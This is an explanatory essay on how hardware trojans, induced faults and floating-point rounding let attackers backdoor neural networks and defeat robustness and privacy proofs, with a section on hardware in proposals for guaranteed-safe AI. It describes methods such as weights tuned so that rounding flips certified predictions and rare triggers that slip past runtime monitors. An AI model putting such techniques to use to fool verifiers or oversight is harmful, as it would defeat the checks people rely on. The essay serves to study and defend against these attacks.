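# How hardware attacks on machine learning stay hidden and defeat proven guarantees

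## Guarantees, chips and the people who could tamper with them

A hardware attack makes a physical machine compute something other than what its program specifies, or leak what the program keeps secret. Such attacks are a particular problem when people rely on a mathematical proof about a machine-learning system. One common kind of proof, the robustness certificate, shows that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. Another, differential privacy, limits how much the results of a computation can reveal about any one person. Both are proofs about mathematics, but the computation has to run on chips that one company designs, another manufactures and often a third operates.

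### From an image to an answer

A neural network is a long calculation whose constants come from training. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a simple function. With inputs 3 and 1, weights 0.5 and −2, and a bias of 1, the total is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5. A common function keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero, so this neuron's output is 0.5. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer of an image classifier produces one score per class, such as stop sign or speed limit, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Anyone who can change the weights, or the arithmetic done with them, can change the prediction.

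Suppose a neural network identifies road signs in photographs from a car's camera. Each image arrives as a grid of numbers, and software loads the network's weights from a file into memory. Engineers have usually run the network through a compiler beforehand, which translates it into instructions for a particular chip and rearranges the arithmetic to save time. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, followed a toy network through one compiler, which turned ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 into 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic.

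An accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks quickly, then does the multiplications and additions. It may be a graphics processor (GPU), a custom chip, or an FPGA, whose circuitry its owner can reprogram. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes an accelerator of the kind a car might use. It has too little memory for the whole network, so software streams the weights and image data to it piece by piece.

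Many accelerators work in floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. A floating-point number is a signed string of digits times a base (usually 2) raised to an exponent. The single-precision format has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits, and the chip rounds whatever does not fit. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, which has 52 bits for the digits.

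Every addition can round, so the order of the additions also matters. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same calculation on two Nvidia GPUs. The exact answer is 1, but the A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.99999905 because the two chips, both working correctly, group the terms differently.

The accelerator returns the scores, software picks the highest, and the car treats the sign as a stop sign. An ordinary prediction like this one needs no random numbers, but training does, and so do some guarantees. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) lists data sampling, the choice of starting weights, optimisation, differential privacy and robustness certification among the uses of randomness. A random number generator, in software or hardware, supplies these numbers.

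### What the two guarantees promise

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify it. A robustness certificate rules this out in the neighbourhood of one particular input:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R, the predicted class of x′ is the same as the predicted class of x.

Here x is the input, such as a photograph stored as a list of pixel values, and x′ is any altered version of it. ‖x′ − x‖ measures the size of the alteration, for instance as the straight-line distance between the two lists. R is the certified radius, the largest alteration that the proof covers. A tester can try only some of the altered images within that radius, whereas the certificate covers all of them. The certificate does not guarantee that the prediction is correct, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still have a valid certificate for that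 prediction.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes two main ways to obtain a certificate. Formal verification analyses the network's calculations and proves limits on the scores it can produce. It takes a lot of computation, scales poorly to large networks and supports only some types of operation. Randomised smoothing returns the answer the classifier is most likely to give when random noise is added to the input. This works for classifiers trained on large image collections, but it reduces accuracy and certifies only some inputs.

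Differential privacy compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A computation M satisfies it with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

M might be a survey tabulation or the training of a neural network. P[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the result falls in S when M runs on D, where the only randomness is M's own. The factor e^ε limits how much more likely one person's data can make any result. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, an increase of roughly 10 per cent. The δ is a small allowance added to that limit, and a careful designer keeps it far below one divided by the number of people in the data. D and D′ can be swapped, so the limit holds in both directions.

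An old survey technique for embarrassing questions satisfies the definition of differential privacy. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A person whose true answer is "yes" therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. All of the protection comes from the randomness of the coin flips, and private training of a neural network relies on random noise in the same way. NIST notes that the US Census Bureau and large technology companies have deployed differential privacy, and it has published guidelines for evaluating vendors' claims about it.

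### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. What the behaviour then does is called the payload. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the standard example, a classifier for US road signs that works normally until someone sticks a yellow Post-it note (the trigger) on a stop sign, and then reports a speed limit (the payload). Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than 1 per cent, so a customer who tried the network on test images would have had no reason to reject it.

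Gu and colleagues explain the idea by imagining two networks side by side. One classifies the sign, the other detects the Post-it, and a final step lets the second overrule the first. In practice the customer usually fixes the network's structure, so the attacker can't add a second network and has to build the detector into the weights. Gu and colleagues did this by adding mislabelled images to the training data. An attacker who controls the chip has more freedom, because the customer's specification of the network does not limit what other circuitry the chip contains.

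*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) applied the idea to chips. A hardware trojan is hidden circuitry added during design or manufacture, and it likewise has a trigger and a payload. Designers of trojans choose rare triggers so that an infected chip passes its normal functional tests. The trigger may be a pattern in the input, as with the Post-it, a count of past runs, or a type of device. The payload may change a score or a weight instead of the final label.

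### Who can reach the machine

The table lists the parties with access to some part of this process, including the model's supplier, who never handles the chips but can exploit how they behave.

| Who | What they can reach | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, or vendor of ready-made circuit blocks | Design files | Add a trojan to the accelerator before manufacture |
| Toolchain supplier | Chip-design software, libraries of standard circuits, compilers | Alter the circuit, or the network's instructions, as the tools produce them |
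| Foundry (the factory that makes the chip) | Layout files, masks, the manufacturing process | Replace or modify parts of the circuit |
| Model supplier | The weights, before deployment | Plant a backdoor, including one that only certain devices set off |
| Cloud operator | The whole running machine and its software | Weights in memory, low-level software, random numbers, the choice of chip |
| Another tenant on the same machine | A share of the same physical memory | Stored bits that belong to someone else |
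| Someone with physical access | Power supply, clock, connectors, debugging ports | Values in the middle of a computation, low-level software; may also copy the model |

Most firms that design chips no longer own a factory. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, consider what can happen after such a firm sends its finished layout to an outside foundry. They see no practical defence against a foundry with unlimited freedom, so they study a more limited attacker who swaps one standard cell (a ready-made block such as a logic gate) for another from the same library. One person with access to the files is enough, for example a foundry employee or an outsider who intercepts the files on the way.

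Their analysis assumes that the design was clean when it left the firm. Other work drops that assumption. *SENTAUR* (2024) points to designers who, short of time, buy design software and circuit blocks from vendors around the world without being sure that either is safe. In *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), the attacker is a library supplier or foundry that rebuilds the insides of the cells. The designer's description of the circuit, a list of cells and their connections, doesn't change, so reviewing it would not reveal the tampering.

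What an attacker can do at this stage depends on what they know about the network. Clements and Lao assume a chip with one network's weights wired into it, so the attacker knows the whole network. But most accelerators run whatever network the customer loads, and Warnecke and colleagues note that this network often does not exist yet when the chip is made. Their attack therefore has two steps. Someone plants a programmable trojan before or during manufacture, and later someone else extracts the network and loads a matching payload, perhaps during a routine car inspection. Warnecke and colleagues judge that states and multinational corporations could do this. They built a working trojan into a commercial accelerator design, so the technical part is more than conjecture, but the attack takes considerable resources because it requires access at two separate points.

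Attackers with physical access to a finished device have other options, which Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey for robots and vehicles in *From bits to atoms*. Attackers have used laser pulses to change the values that a small control chip reads from its memory. A brief drop in supply voltage or a distorted clock signal can make a processor miscalculate or skip an instruction, and a debugging port that the manufacturer left open may give direct access to memory. Feng, Zhang and colleagues extrapolate from these attacks on ordinary processors to what such faults would do to a neural network in the middle of a decision. There is stronger evidence that attackers can steal a model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes an attack that recovers entire networks from the unencrypted traffic between a computer and its GPU. An attacker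 could then use the stolen copy to design a payload.

A cloud operator owns the machine, so it has all the options of a physical intruder and also controls the software. The best-known study of a dishonest cloud service is still by Gu and colleagues, whose attacker trains the network for the customer and returns it with a backdoor, without touching the hardware. Other customers of the same cloud have far less access. Their programs run in separate virtual machines, but these can share memory chips. One customer can then use Rowhammer, which flips stored bits by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells, to change data in another's virtual machine. *Cascade* (2026), on attacks that combine software and hardware weaknesses, cites work on Rowhammer between virtual machines from as early as 2016.

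### Three kinds of attack

These attacks either alter the chip's design or disturb the chip while it runs. Tampered hardware contains extra circuitry that no software update can remove. In an induced fault, the chip is built as designed, but an attacker disturbs its operation with a laser, through its voltage or through its memory. Clements and Lao make the same distinction, placing trojans in a device's production and fault injection in its use. A corrupted random number generator can belong to either group, depending on whether someone altered its circuit or disturbed a sound one.

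An attacker who tampers with the model can leave the hardware alone and adjust the weights so that normally harmless rounding differences between devices decide the answer. Möller and colleagues moved the boundary between two classes very close to a chosen image, so that the image gets one label on the GPU where developers test the network and another on the GPU where customers use it. Such attacks succeeded in more than nine out of ten trials on common image classifiers, none of which had a proven guarantee. Chen and colleagues similarly relied on an ordinary, unmodified compiler. The trigger has no effect on their networks until the compiler has processed them.

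Szász and colleagues attacked robustness guarantees by building networks whose behavior depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic used to run them. Every verifier they tested (a program that issues robustness certificates) failed to bound what those networks computed once deployed.

The differences affect where a defender could find evidence. Comparing the weights in memory with a trusted copy can expose a flipped bit, but it misses the trojan of Warnecke and colleagues, which replaces weights only inside the accelerator. It also misses a tampered model whenever the trusted copy came from the attacker. Some attacks fit more than one category. In *HAMLOCK* (2025), a dishonest hardware manufacturer builds a trojan to match small changes in the network's weights. The altered weights pass checks on the model alone because they do harm only on the matching chip.

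## How a proof depends on correct computation

Weights that do harm only on a matching chip can pass a mathematical proof as easily as they pass a test. The proof concerns the weights and the formula that combines them, and the harm comes from a circuit that appears in neither. To get from a proof to a claim about a machine, a user has to reason in three steps:

1. The function f has property P.
2. This machine computes f.
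3. Therefore this machine has property P.

The theorem shows only that the function f has property P. That the machine computes f is a claim about a physical object, which people support with tests, inspections and confidence in their suppliers. The guarantee is therefore that P holds for the machine if the machine computes f. A hardware attack makes that condition false. Logically, a conditional statement is still true when its condition is false, so nobody who rereads the proof will find a mistake in it, but it no longer supports any conclusion about this machine. P may still hold by luck, for instance because a trojan's trigger never occurs.

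Szász and colleagues distinguish two functions that a user can confuse. The theoretical model is the network as a function on real numbers, which is what most proofs are about. The deployed model is the function that a particular machine computes when it runs the network. Rounding makes the two differ slightly even on a machine that hasn't been tampered with, but a hardware attack can make them differ as much as the attacker likes.

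Privacy guarantees depend on correct computation in the same way. Suppose the coin in the survey on embarrassing questions always lands tails. Everyone then answers truthfully, so the probability of a "yes" is 1 for respondents whose true answer is yes and 0 for the rest. With δ at zero, no finite ε allows that difference. The privacy theorem is still true, but it assumes a fair coin, so it doesn't apply to this survey.

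### An example with three numbers

Take a classifier with two inputs, weights w = (3, 4) and bias b = −5. Its score is

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

The classifier answers class A if the score is zero or more and B if it is negative. For the input (3, 2), the score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, so the answer is A with a margin of 12.

Now alter the input by d = (d₁, d₂). The score becomes 12 + 3d₁ + 4d₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the added part can't be lower than −‖w‖ · ‖d‖, and the length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5. So

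s(x + d) ≥ 12 − 5‖d‖,

which stays at zero or above as long as ‖d‖ ≤ 12/5 = 2.4. That is the certified radius. No larger radius would be correct, because a move of 2.4 straight towards the boundary ends at (1.56, 0.08), where the score is exactly 0, and the slightest further step gives class B.

Suppose the chip that runs this classifier contains a trojan whose payload reverses the sign of the score on the thousandth run. On that run the chip returns −12 for the input (3, 2), and the software reports class B. The class has changed although the input has not, and the certificate covers every alteration up to 2.4. The proof is still correct, and s(3, 2) is still 12, but the chip is computing a different function, which depends on the run count as well as the input, and nobody has proved anything about that function. A trigger in the input has a similar effect. If the payload acts whenever the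 first number is exactly 3.01, the chip returns −12.03 instead of 12.03 for (3.01, 2), which is only 0.01 from the certified input.

An attacker can also target the certifier, which is the program that computes the certificate together with the hardware it runs on. Suppose its chip returns a margin of 24 instead of 12. The program divides by 5 and states a radius of 4.8, which means that every input within 4.8 of (3, 2) should get the same class as (3, 2). The input (1.2, −0.4) is only 3 away, but the classifier, working correctly, gives it a score of 3.6 − 1.6 − 5 = −3, which is class B, so the certificate is false.

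| | Score returned for (3, 2) | Class | Stated radius | Alteration needed to change the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | A | 2.4 | Just over 2.4 |
| Attack on the deployed model, once triggered | −12 | B | 2.4 | None |
| Attack on the certifier | 12 | A | 4.8 | Just over 2.4 |

An attacker who corrupts the certifier still needs someone to supply a harmful input at a distance between 2.4 and 4.8, because the payload only hides that such inputs exist. The payload must also change the margin without changing the length of w in proportion. If the chip doubled all three constants, to (6, 8) and −10, the margin would be 24 and the length 10, so the radius would still be 2.4. An error that shrinks the margin is less dangerous. A reported margin of 6 gives a radius of 1.2, a guarantee that is true but weaker, and it might lead a cautious system to reject inputs it could have accepted.

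The two attacks require different checks. Anyone with the weights and a sound computer can catch the corrupted certifier by recalculating the radius and getting 2.4 instead of 4.8. Recalculating the radius doesn't reveal a payload in the deployed model, because 2.4 is the correct radius. Detecting that payload by its effects requires comparing the running chip's outputs with the formula, including on a run where the trigger is present.

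Engineers may compute a certificate once on a workstation and then run the model for years on another chip, so an attacker has to choose which machine to target. In randomised smoothing, the certifier runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input. If one accelerator does all the work, a single payload can corrupt both the prediction and its certificate.

These effects follow from arithmetic, and the example doesn't show how hard they would be to cause in a real certified system. The closest evidence comes from Szász and colleagues, who showed that verifiers are unsound for deployed networks, but they used specially built networks and ordinary rounding on untampered hardware.

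### What the guarantee has to trust

Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means that the guarantee relies on these parts, whether or not they are reliable. For the small classifier, the base includes the memory that holds 3, 4 and −5, the circuits that multiply and add, the compiler, the operating system and the code that turns a score into a class. It also includes the certifier's program and the machine that runs it.

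A stronger proof can take software off this list. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory). Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code does what its specification says, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct. The project has since extended the proof to the binary instructions that the processor runs, a step it calls binary correctness. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users on architectures that support this step no longer need to trust the compiler or the linker (the program that joins compiled pieces together), but they still need to trust the hardware.

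A proof about a program must start from a statement of what its instructions do. A proof that stops at the C code relies on the compiler to preserve the meaning of that code. Checking the binary replaces this reliance with a theorem, but the theorem starts from a statement of how the processor carries out each binary instruction. Any proof about software therefore depends on the processor behaving as stated, so even a perfect proof about the small classifier's code would not change the score of −12.

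The seL4 project publishes its assumptions, and several of them correspond to known kinds of attack. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from attacks on other systems, not a record of attacks on seL4.

| What seL4 assumes | What could break the assumption |
|---|---|
| Nobody has tampered with the hardware, and it behaves as the formal model predicts | A hardware trojan, or bits that an attacker flips in memory |
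| The hardware runs within its operating conditions | A deliberate drop in voltage or a distorted clock signal |
| Devices that can access memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved | A tampered accelerator that overwrites the kernel |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak (needed only for the confidentiality proof) | Secrets that show up in how long an operation takes |
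| Hand-written assembly code (about 340 lines on ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | An error or a malicious change in those lines |

seL4's developers say they know the assumption about leaks is false. Their confidentiality result therefore covers only the channels in the model, which don't include timing. The assumption about devices matters for machine learning because many accelerators read and write main memory on their own. seL4 requires verified drivers for such devices, but a correct driver can't ensure that a tampered device follows its commands.

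Elsewhere the project words its claims as conditionals. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists common programming errors that the proofs rule out if their assumptions are true. The developers argue that listing the assumptions is a strength, because people can check a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code that might be wrong. That is fair, although an attacker can use the same list to choose what to target.

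A guarantee also relies on whatever checked the proof. The checking software can be very small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a 300-line Python checker for the Metamath proof language. A program of that size can run on several unrelated machines, so an attacker would have to corrupt all of them to get a false proof accepted. Repeating the check protects the certifier but not the deployed model.

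### The dispute over verifying physical machines

Proofs about programs go back to the 1940s. According to the AI researcher John McCarthy in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each showed how to prove a small program correct, Turing in 1948. Forty years later, a dispute broke out over the gap between such a proof and a physical machine. The philosopher James Fetzer claimed in *Program Verification* (1988) that the idea of verifying programs rests on an equivocation between algorithms and programs. In his view, people can use deduction to prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but deduction alone cannot establish how a program, which is a causal model of that structure, will perform. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing program performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

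Ten computer scientists wrote to *Communications of the ACM*, which had published Fetzer's article, to call it ill-informed, irresponsible and dangerous. In *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), they said he had attacked a straw man, because researchers had never promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on physical hardware and had carefully stated the limits of their proofs. They also accused him of ignoring a large body of work that applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware.

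Fetzer replied in the same issue that real compilers and hardware are physical things, so their properties can be known only through experience. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract structures, from the inconclusive, relative verification possible for physical systems. He objected to pursuing verification in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program performs, but denied having called it useless. In a later online exchange, Fetzer said he had consistently accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

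A more practical reply to Fetzer would be that sound chips seldom fail by themselves, so the gap between program and machine rarely matters. This is a good answer for accidents but a much weaker one for attacks, because an attacker can look for whichever part the proof leaves out. We can also infer little about how often someone will make chips fail from how often they fail by themselves.

Thirty years after the exchange of letters, Ladkin (2019) refuted the bare claim that verification is impossible in *Fetzer*, a post to a system-safety mailing list. His argument is a few lines long. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If everything satisfies the specification, the proof takes one step, even for a program that runs on real hardware. But such a specification also allows the small classifier to return −12.

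Despite the insults, Fetzer and the ten letter-writers all accepted that a proof by itself does not guarantee what a physical computer will do. They disagreed about whether anyone had ever claimed that it does. An attack on hardware exploits this limit of proofs.

### Hardware in proposals for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers now want to use proofs to control advanced AI, so they have to explain how they would deal with the hardware. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three components: a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so it is conditional in the same way as a robustness certificate.

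Dalrymple and colleagues write that attackers have already hacked some formally verified systems by compromising physical properties of the hardware, and they cite a 2019 review of Rowhammer by Mutlu and Kim. They don't name the systems or say that any of them ran a neural network, so the danger to certified networks remains an inference. They propose extending proofs to the hardware. Each sensor, memory device and microprocessor would come with a physics-based proof that it meets its specification and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Larger systems would then be built from these parts.

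The plan comes from Tegmark and Omohundro, who call such a device provably compliant hardware. One of their examples is a GPU that runs only programs that come with a proof that they follow set rules. They say that security in this scheme depends on the hardware that checks the proofs. To protect it, they suggest sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure, and a mechanism that erases the device's cryptographic keys when the sensors detect an intruder. They point out that an attacker could trigger that mechanism on purpose to put the device out of service. Their list of unsolved problems includes a rigorous framework for such hardware and a proof that it detects every physically possible attack.

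They also argue that anything weaker than proof is insufficient. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. But a tampered chip does not satisfy axioms that describe an untampered one, so the property can have a valid proof and still fail on that chip.

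Andrew Dickson gives an example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* from the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but the guarantee did not cover a short circuit or a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with no backdoors or manufacturing defects. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model does not remove the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He adds that conclusions about a network are irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers.

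Nora Ammann, who co-authored the proposal, answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She writes that cryptographic authentication could tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that users would also need to trust that nobody had tampered with the hardware. A cryptographic signature can show which chip gave an answer, but a chip with a trojan in its multiplier still has the same key and signs wrong answers with it.

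Ammann also recommends a runtime monitor, which watches the system in operation and switches to a more conservative mode when the data depart from the model's predictions. A commenter under her post likes the idea but says it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. A monitor still seems useful in that case, because the guarantee holds only if the theorem's assumptions do, and proving the theorem doesn't test them. A monitor can test them, but only if it can detect the deviation, and a rare trigger produces no deviation until the payload acts.

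The blog post *Provably Safe AI* (2023) notes that proofs about hardware depend on how well the theorem prover can observe the hardware, and calls this a relatively minor problem. That may be right for random defects, but the designer of a trojan chooses the change to the hardware so that observers will miss it.

### Including the hardware in the proof

The theorem can include a model of the chip, H. The guarantee is then that if the chip behaves as H describes, the machine computes f, and so P holds. Tegmark and Omohundro note that engineers were routinely using automated provers on chip designs by 2000.

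Trying to prove that the complete design meets its specification can expose a trojan. The proof has to cover every input and every internal state, including the state where the run counter is at 1,000. In that state, the small classifier's specification requires a score of 12 but the circuit returns −12, so no valid proof can show that the two always agree. The failed proof points to a problem that a tester would need a thousand runs to see. This works only if H describes the whole design, including circuit blocks from outside vendors, and if the specification rules out anything extra.

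The other gain is that H can allow for some errors. Ammann calls this sound overapproximation, meaning that the model may be vague about what the hardware does as long as the truth lies within the range it gives. Suppose H says only that the chip's score is within 2 of the correct one. The machine's score is then at least

12 − 5‖d‖ − 2,

and the certified radius shrinks from 2.4 to (12 − 2)/5 = 2. That certificate survives ordinary rounding and any fault that moves the score by no more than 2. Some proofs allow for faulty weights in a similar way.

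The reversal from 12 to −12 is an error of 24. If the proof allows for an error above 12, the bound is negative even when the input is unaltered, so there is nothing to certify. An accurate model of a chip that might contain an arbitrary payload has to permit every output, so nothing useful can be proved from it. To prove anything, H must limit what an attacker can do, and that limit is an assumption about the attacker.

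H also describes a design, but users run manufactured chips. *A realistic view of formal verification* (Brendan, 2022), another mailing-list post, calls the relationship between the two a possibly more subtle threat to the whole project of assuring digital systems. If a foundry swaps one standard cell for another, the proof still holds for the original layout, but the chip no longer has that layout. A supplier can also rebuild the inside of a cell without invalidating the proof, if H represents the cell only by its intended function. Tamper sensors don't help if the trojan was already in the chip when they first switched on. A chip that matches its design can still behave in ways H doesn't describe when someone cuts its voltage or flips bits in its memory.

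Including the hardware in the proof therefore replaces the assumption that the machine computes f with the assumption that the chip matches H and will stay within H's limits while it runs. The new assumption is more specific, and it gives an inspector with a microscope a description to compare the chip against. An alternative is to make the chip supply, with each answer, a proof that it did that calculation correctly. Users then no longer have to trust the accelerator to get the answer right, but they do have to trust the device that checks the proof.

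## Arithmetic differences between the proved and the running model

Two chips that work as designed can return slightly different scores when they run the same neural network on the same image in floating-point arithmetic. It is therefore unclear whether the calculation has one correct result, as a proof of correctness assumes. An attacker can exploit these differences through the model or the input alone, without tampering with the chips.

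### Precision and order

A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, of which the chip stores 23 and omits the leading 1. That is enough to represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216). Just above that, the representable numbers are 2 apart, so 16,777,217 falls halfway between two of them, and the usual rounding rule gives 16,777,216. A chip that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right in single precision therefore loses the 1 at the first step and returns 0. It returns 1 if it uses double precision, which has 53 significant digits, or if it does the subtraction first, as 2^24 − 2^24 + 1.

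One neuron may add hundreds of products, and a GPU splits that sum among threads. Each thread adds up its own share, neighbouring threads combine their subtotals, and larger groups then combine theirs (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*). The grouping depends on which kernel (a small program for one operation) the software library picks for speed. That choice can change with the GPU, the library version and the batch size, which is the number of inputs processed together. Yang and colleagues cite a measurement on a language model with 7 billion parameters, run in a 16-bit format, in which such changes moved accuracy by up to nine percentage points without any attack.

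### False certificates for ordinary networks

An attacker who controls only the input can already produce false certificates. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked networks that the verifier MIPVerify had declared robust. They first darkened an image until the verifier could only just certify it. Then they used the verifier to find the image within the permitted distance on which the correct class won by the smallest margin, which was less than the typical rounding error. Finally, they made tiny random changes to that image until rounding error made the network misclassify it. They did this for several ways of computing a convolution (a common type of layer) in PyTorch, on CPUs and GPUs. Each had its own pattern of rounding errors, so each needed its own search.

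Rounding can also affect the certificate itself by making the computed radius slightly too large. Harmful inputs may then lie between the true radius and the stated one. In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for such inputs by moving straight from the original input towards the decision boundary, stopping at the stated radius and trying thousands of neighbouring floating-point values.

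Their success rate depended on how they measured distance. Using ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can understate a distance, they broke the certificates of about half of the random linear classifiers (each a single weighted sum) they tried. The rate fell to about 5 per cent when they required proof that the harmful input lay within the stated radius. For linear classifiers trained to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, the highest rates were 23 per cent with floating-point measurement and 0.16 per cent with proof. They tested neural networks only with floating-point measurement. On one ordinarily trained network, a verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of the 9,671 distances at which they had already found a harmful image. Certificates from randomised smoothing failed in up to 21 per cent of cases.

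Most of these violations matter little in practice, because the harmful input sits at the edge of the radius. In one example the error was in the thirteenth decimal place, and an input slightly further out would be just as concerning. But Jin and colleagues also built a linear classifier with extreme values whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. The size of the error depends on the model and the data, so subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius does not reliably fix the problem.

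Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for larger violations in three image classifiers. The certifier's code is formally verified, and it calculates in exact fractions, so it never rounds. Murray found counterexamples for all three networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii that people normally use, the search found no certified test image with a misclassified neighbour. Rounding in the deployed model therefore seems to be a small problem for honestly trained networks.

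### Weights that magnify rounding

Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the sum, so an attacker who supplies the model can make them much larger. Take the earlier classifier with weights (3, 4) and bias −5, and suppose its supplier adds 2^24 at the start of the sum and subtracts it at the end:

s(x) = 2^24 + 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 − 2^24.

In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so the input (3, 2) keeps its score of 12 and its certified radius of 2.4. The input (1.6, 0.1) is 2.36 away, which puts it inside the radius, and its exact score is 4.8 + 0.4 − 5 = 0.2, or class A. A single-precision chip that adds from left to right gets something else:

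| Number added | Exact total | Single-precision total |
|---|---|---|
| 2^24 | 2^24 | 2^24 |
| 4.8 | 2^24 + 4.8 | 2^24 + 4 |
| 0.4 | 2^24 + 5.2 | 2^24 + 4 |
| −5 | 2^24 + 0.2 | 2^24 − 1 |
| −2^24 | 0.2 | −1 |

The chip returns −1, which is class B, so the certificate is false for the deployed model. A tester who tries (3, 2) on the same chip sees the expected score of 12, because the rounding errors happen to cancel.

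Murray did much the same to the three image classifiers. The attack added a bias of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier, and a compensating bias to the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the exact certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the normal radius. For 24 of those images, Murray found another image within the radius that the deployed network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for a clothing classifier and 370, nearly 8 per cent of those issued, for a classifier of small colour photographs. All three networks had ordinary accuracy, and the certificates failed at distances that users care about. The search may have missed other false certificates.

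Zombori and colleagues had earlier built a backdoored network that fooled a verifier. According to Szász and colleagues, it did so by causing numerical errors in the verifier's own optimisation software, so it did not work on verifiers that handle their own rounding carefully. Szász and colleagues then showed that careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

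A verifier is sound if everything it declares true is true. Szász and colleagues distinguish soundness for the theoretical model from soundness for the deployed model. They write the theoretical model as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for the weights and biases, and the deployed model as r(x; θ, E), where E is the environment: the number format, hardware, software optimisations and order of operations. If the order can vary from run to run, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs that could occur.

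To state the condition simply, suppose the network outputs the lead of the predicted class over each other class, so that no output is negative as long as the prediction holds. A theoretically sound verifier proves that f(x; θ) ≥ 0 for every x within the radius. A practically sound verifier proves that

for every x within the radius that the machine can represent, and every z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0.

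Running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't turn the first kind of soundness into the second, because the result is still about f.

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic to account for rounding. They replace each number with a lower and an upper limit, and after every operation they round the lower limit down and the upper limit up. Szász and colleagues prove that the final interval contains the chip's answer if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the chip. If the order differs, the interval may not contain the answer. Suppose the verifier computes (1 + 1) + 2^24 in single precision. Both steps are exact, so the interval contains only 16,777,218. A chip that starts with 2^24 and adds the ones separately rounds back to 2^24 after each addition and returns 16,777,216.

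The verifier could look for the order that gives the lowest result, but ten numbers can be grouped in more than 34 million ways, and no simple rule finds the right one. Adding the largest numbers first, for example, doesn't always give the minimum. For 2^24 and three copies of 1.25, that order gives 2^24 + 6, whereas adding the small numbers first gives 2^24 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect the general problem is NP-hard, in which case there is probably no fast method.

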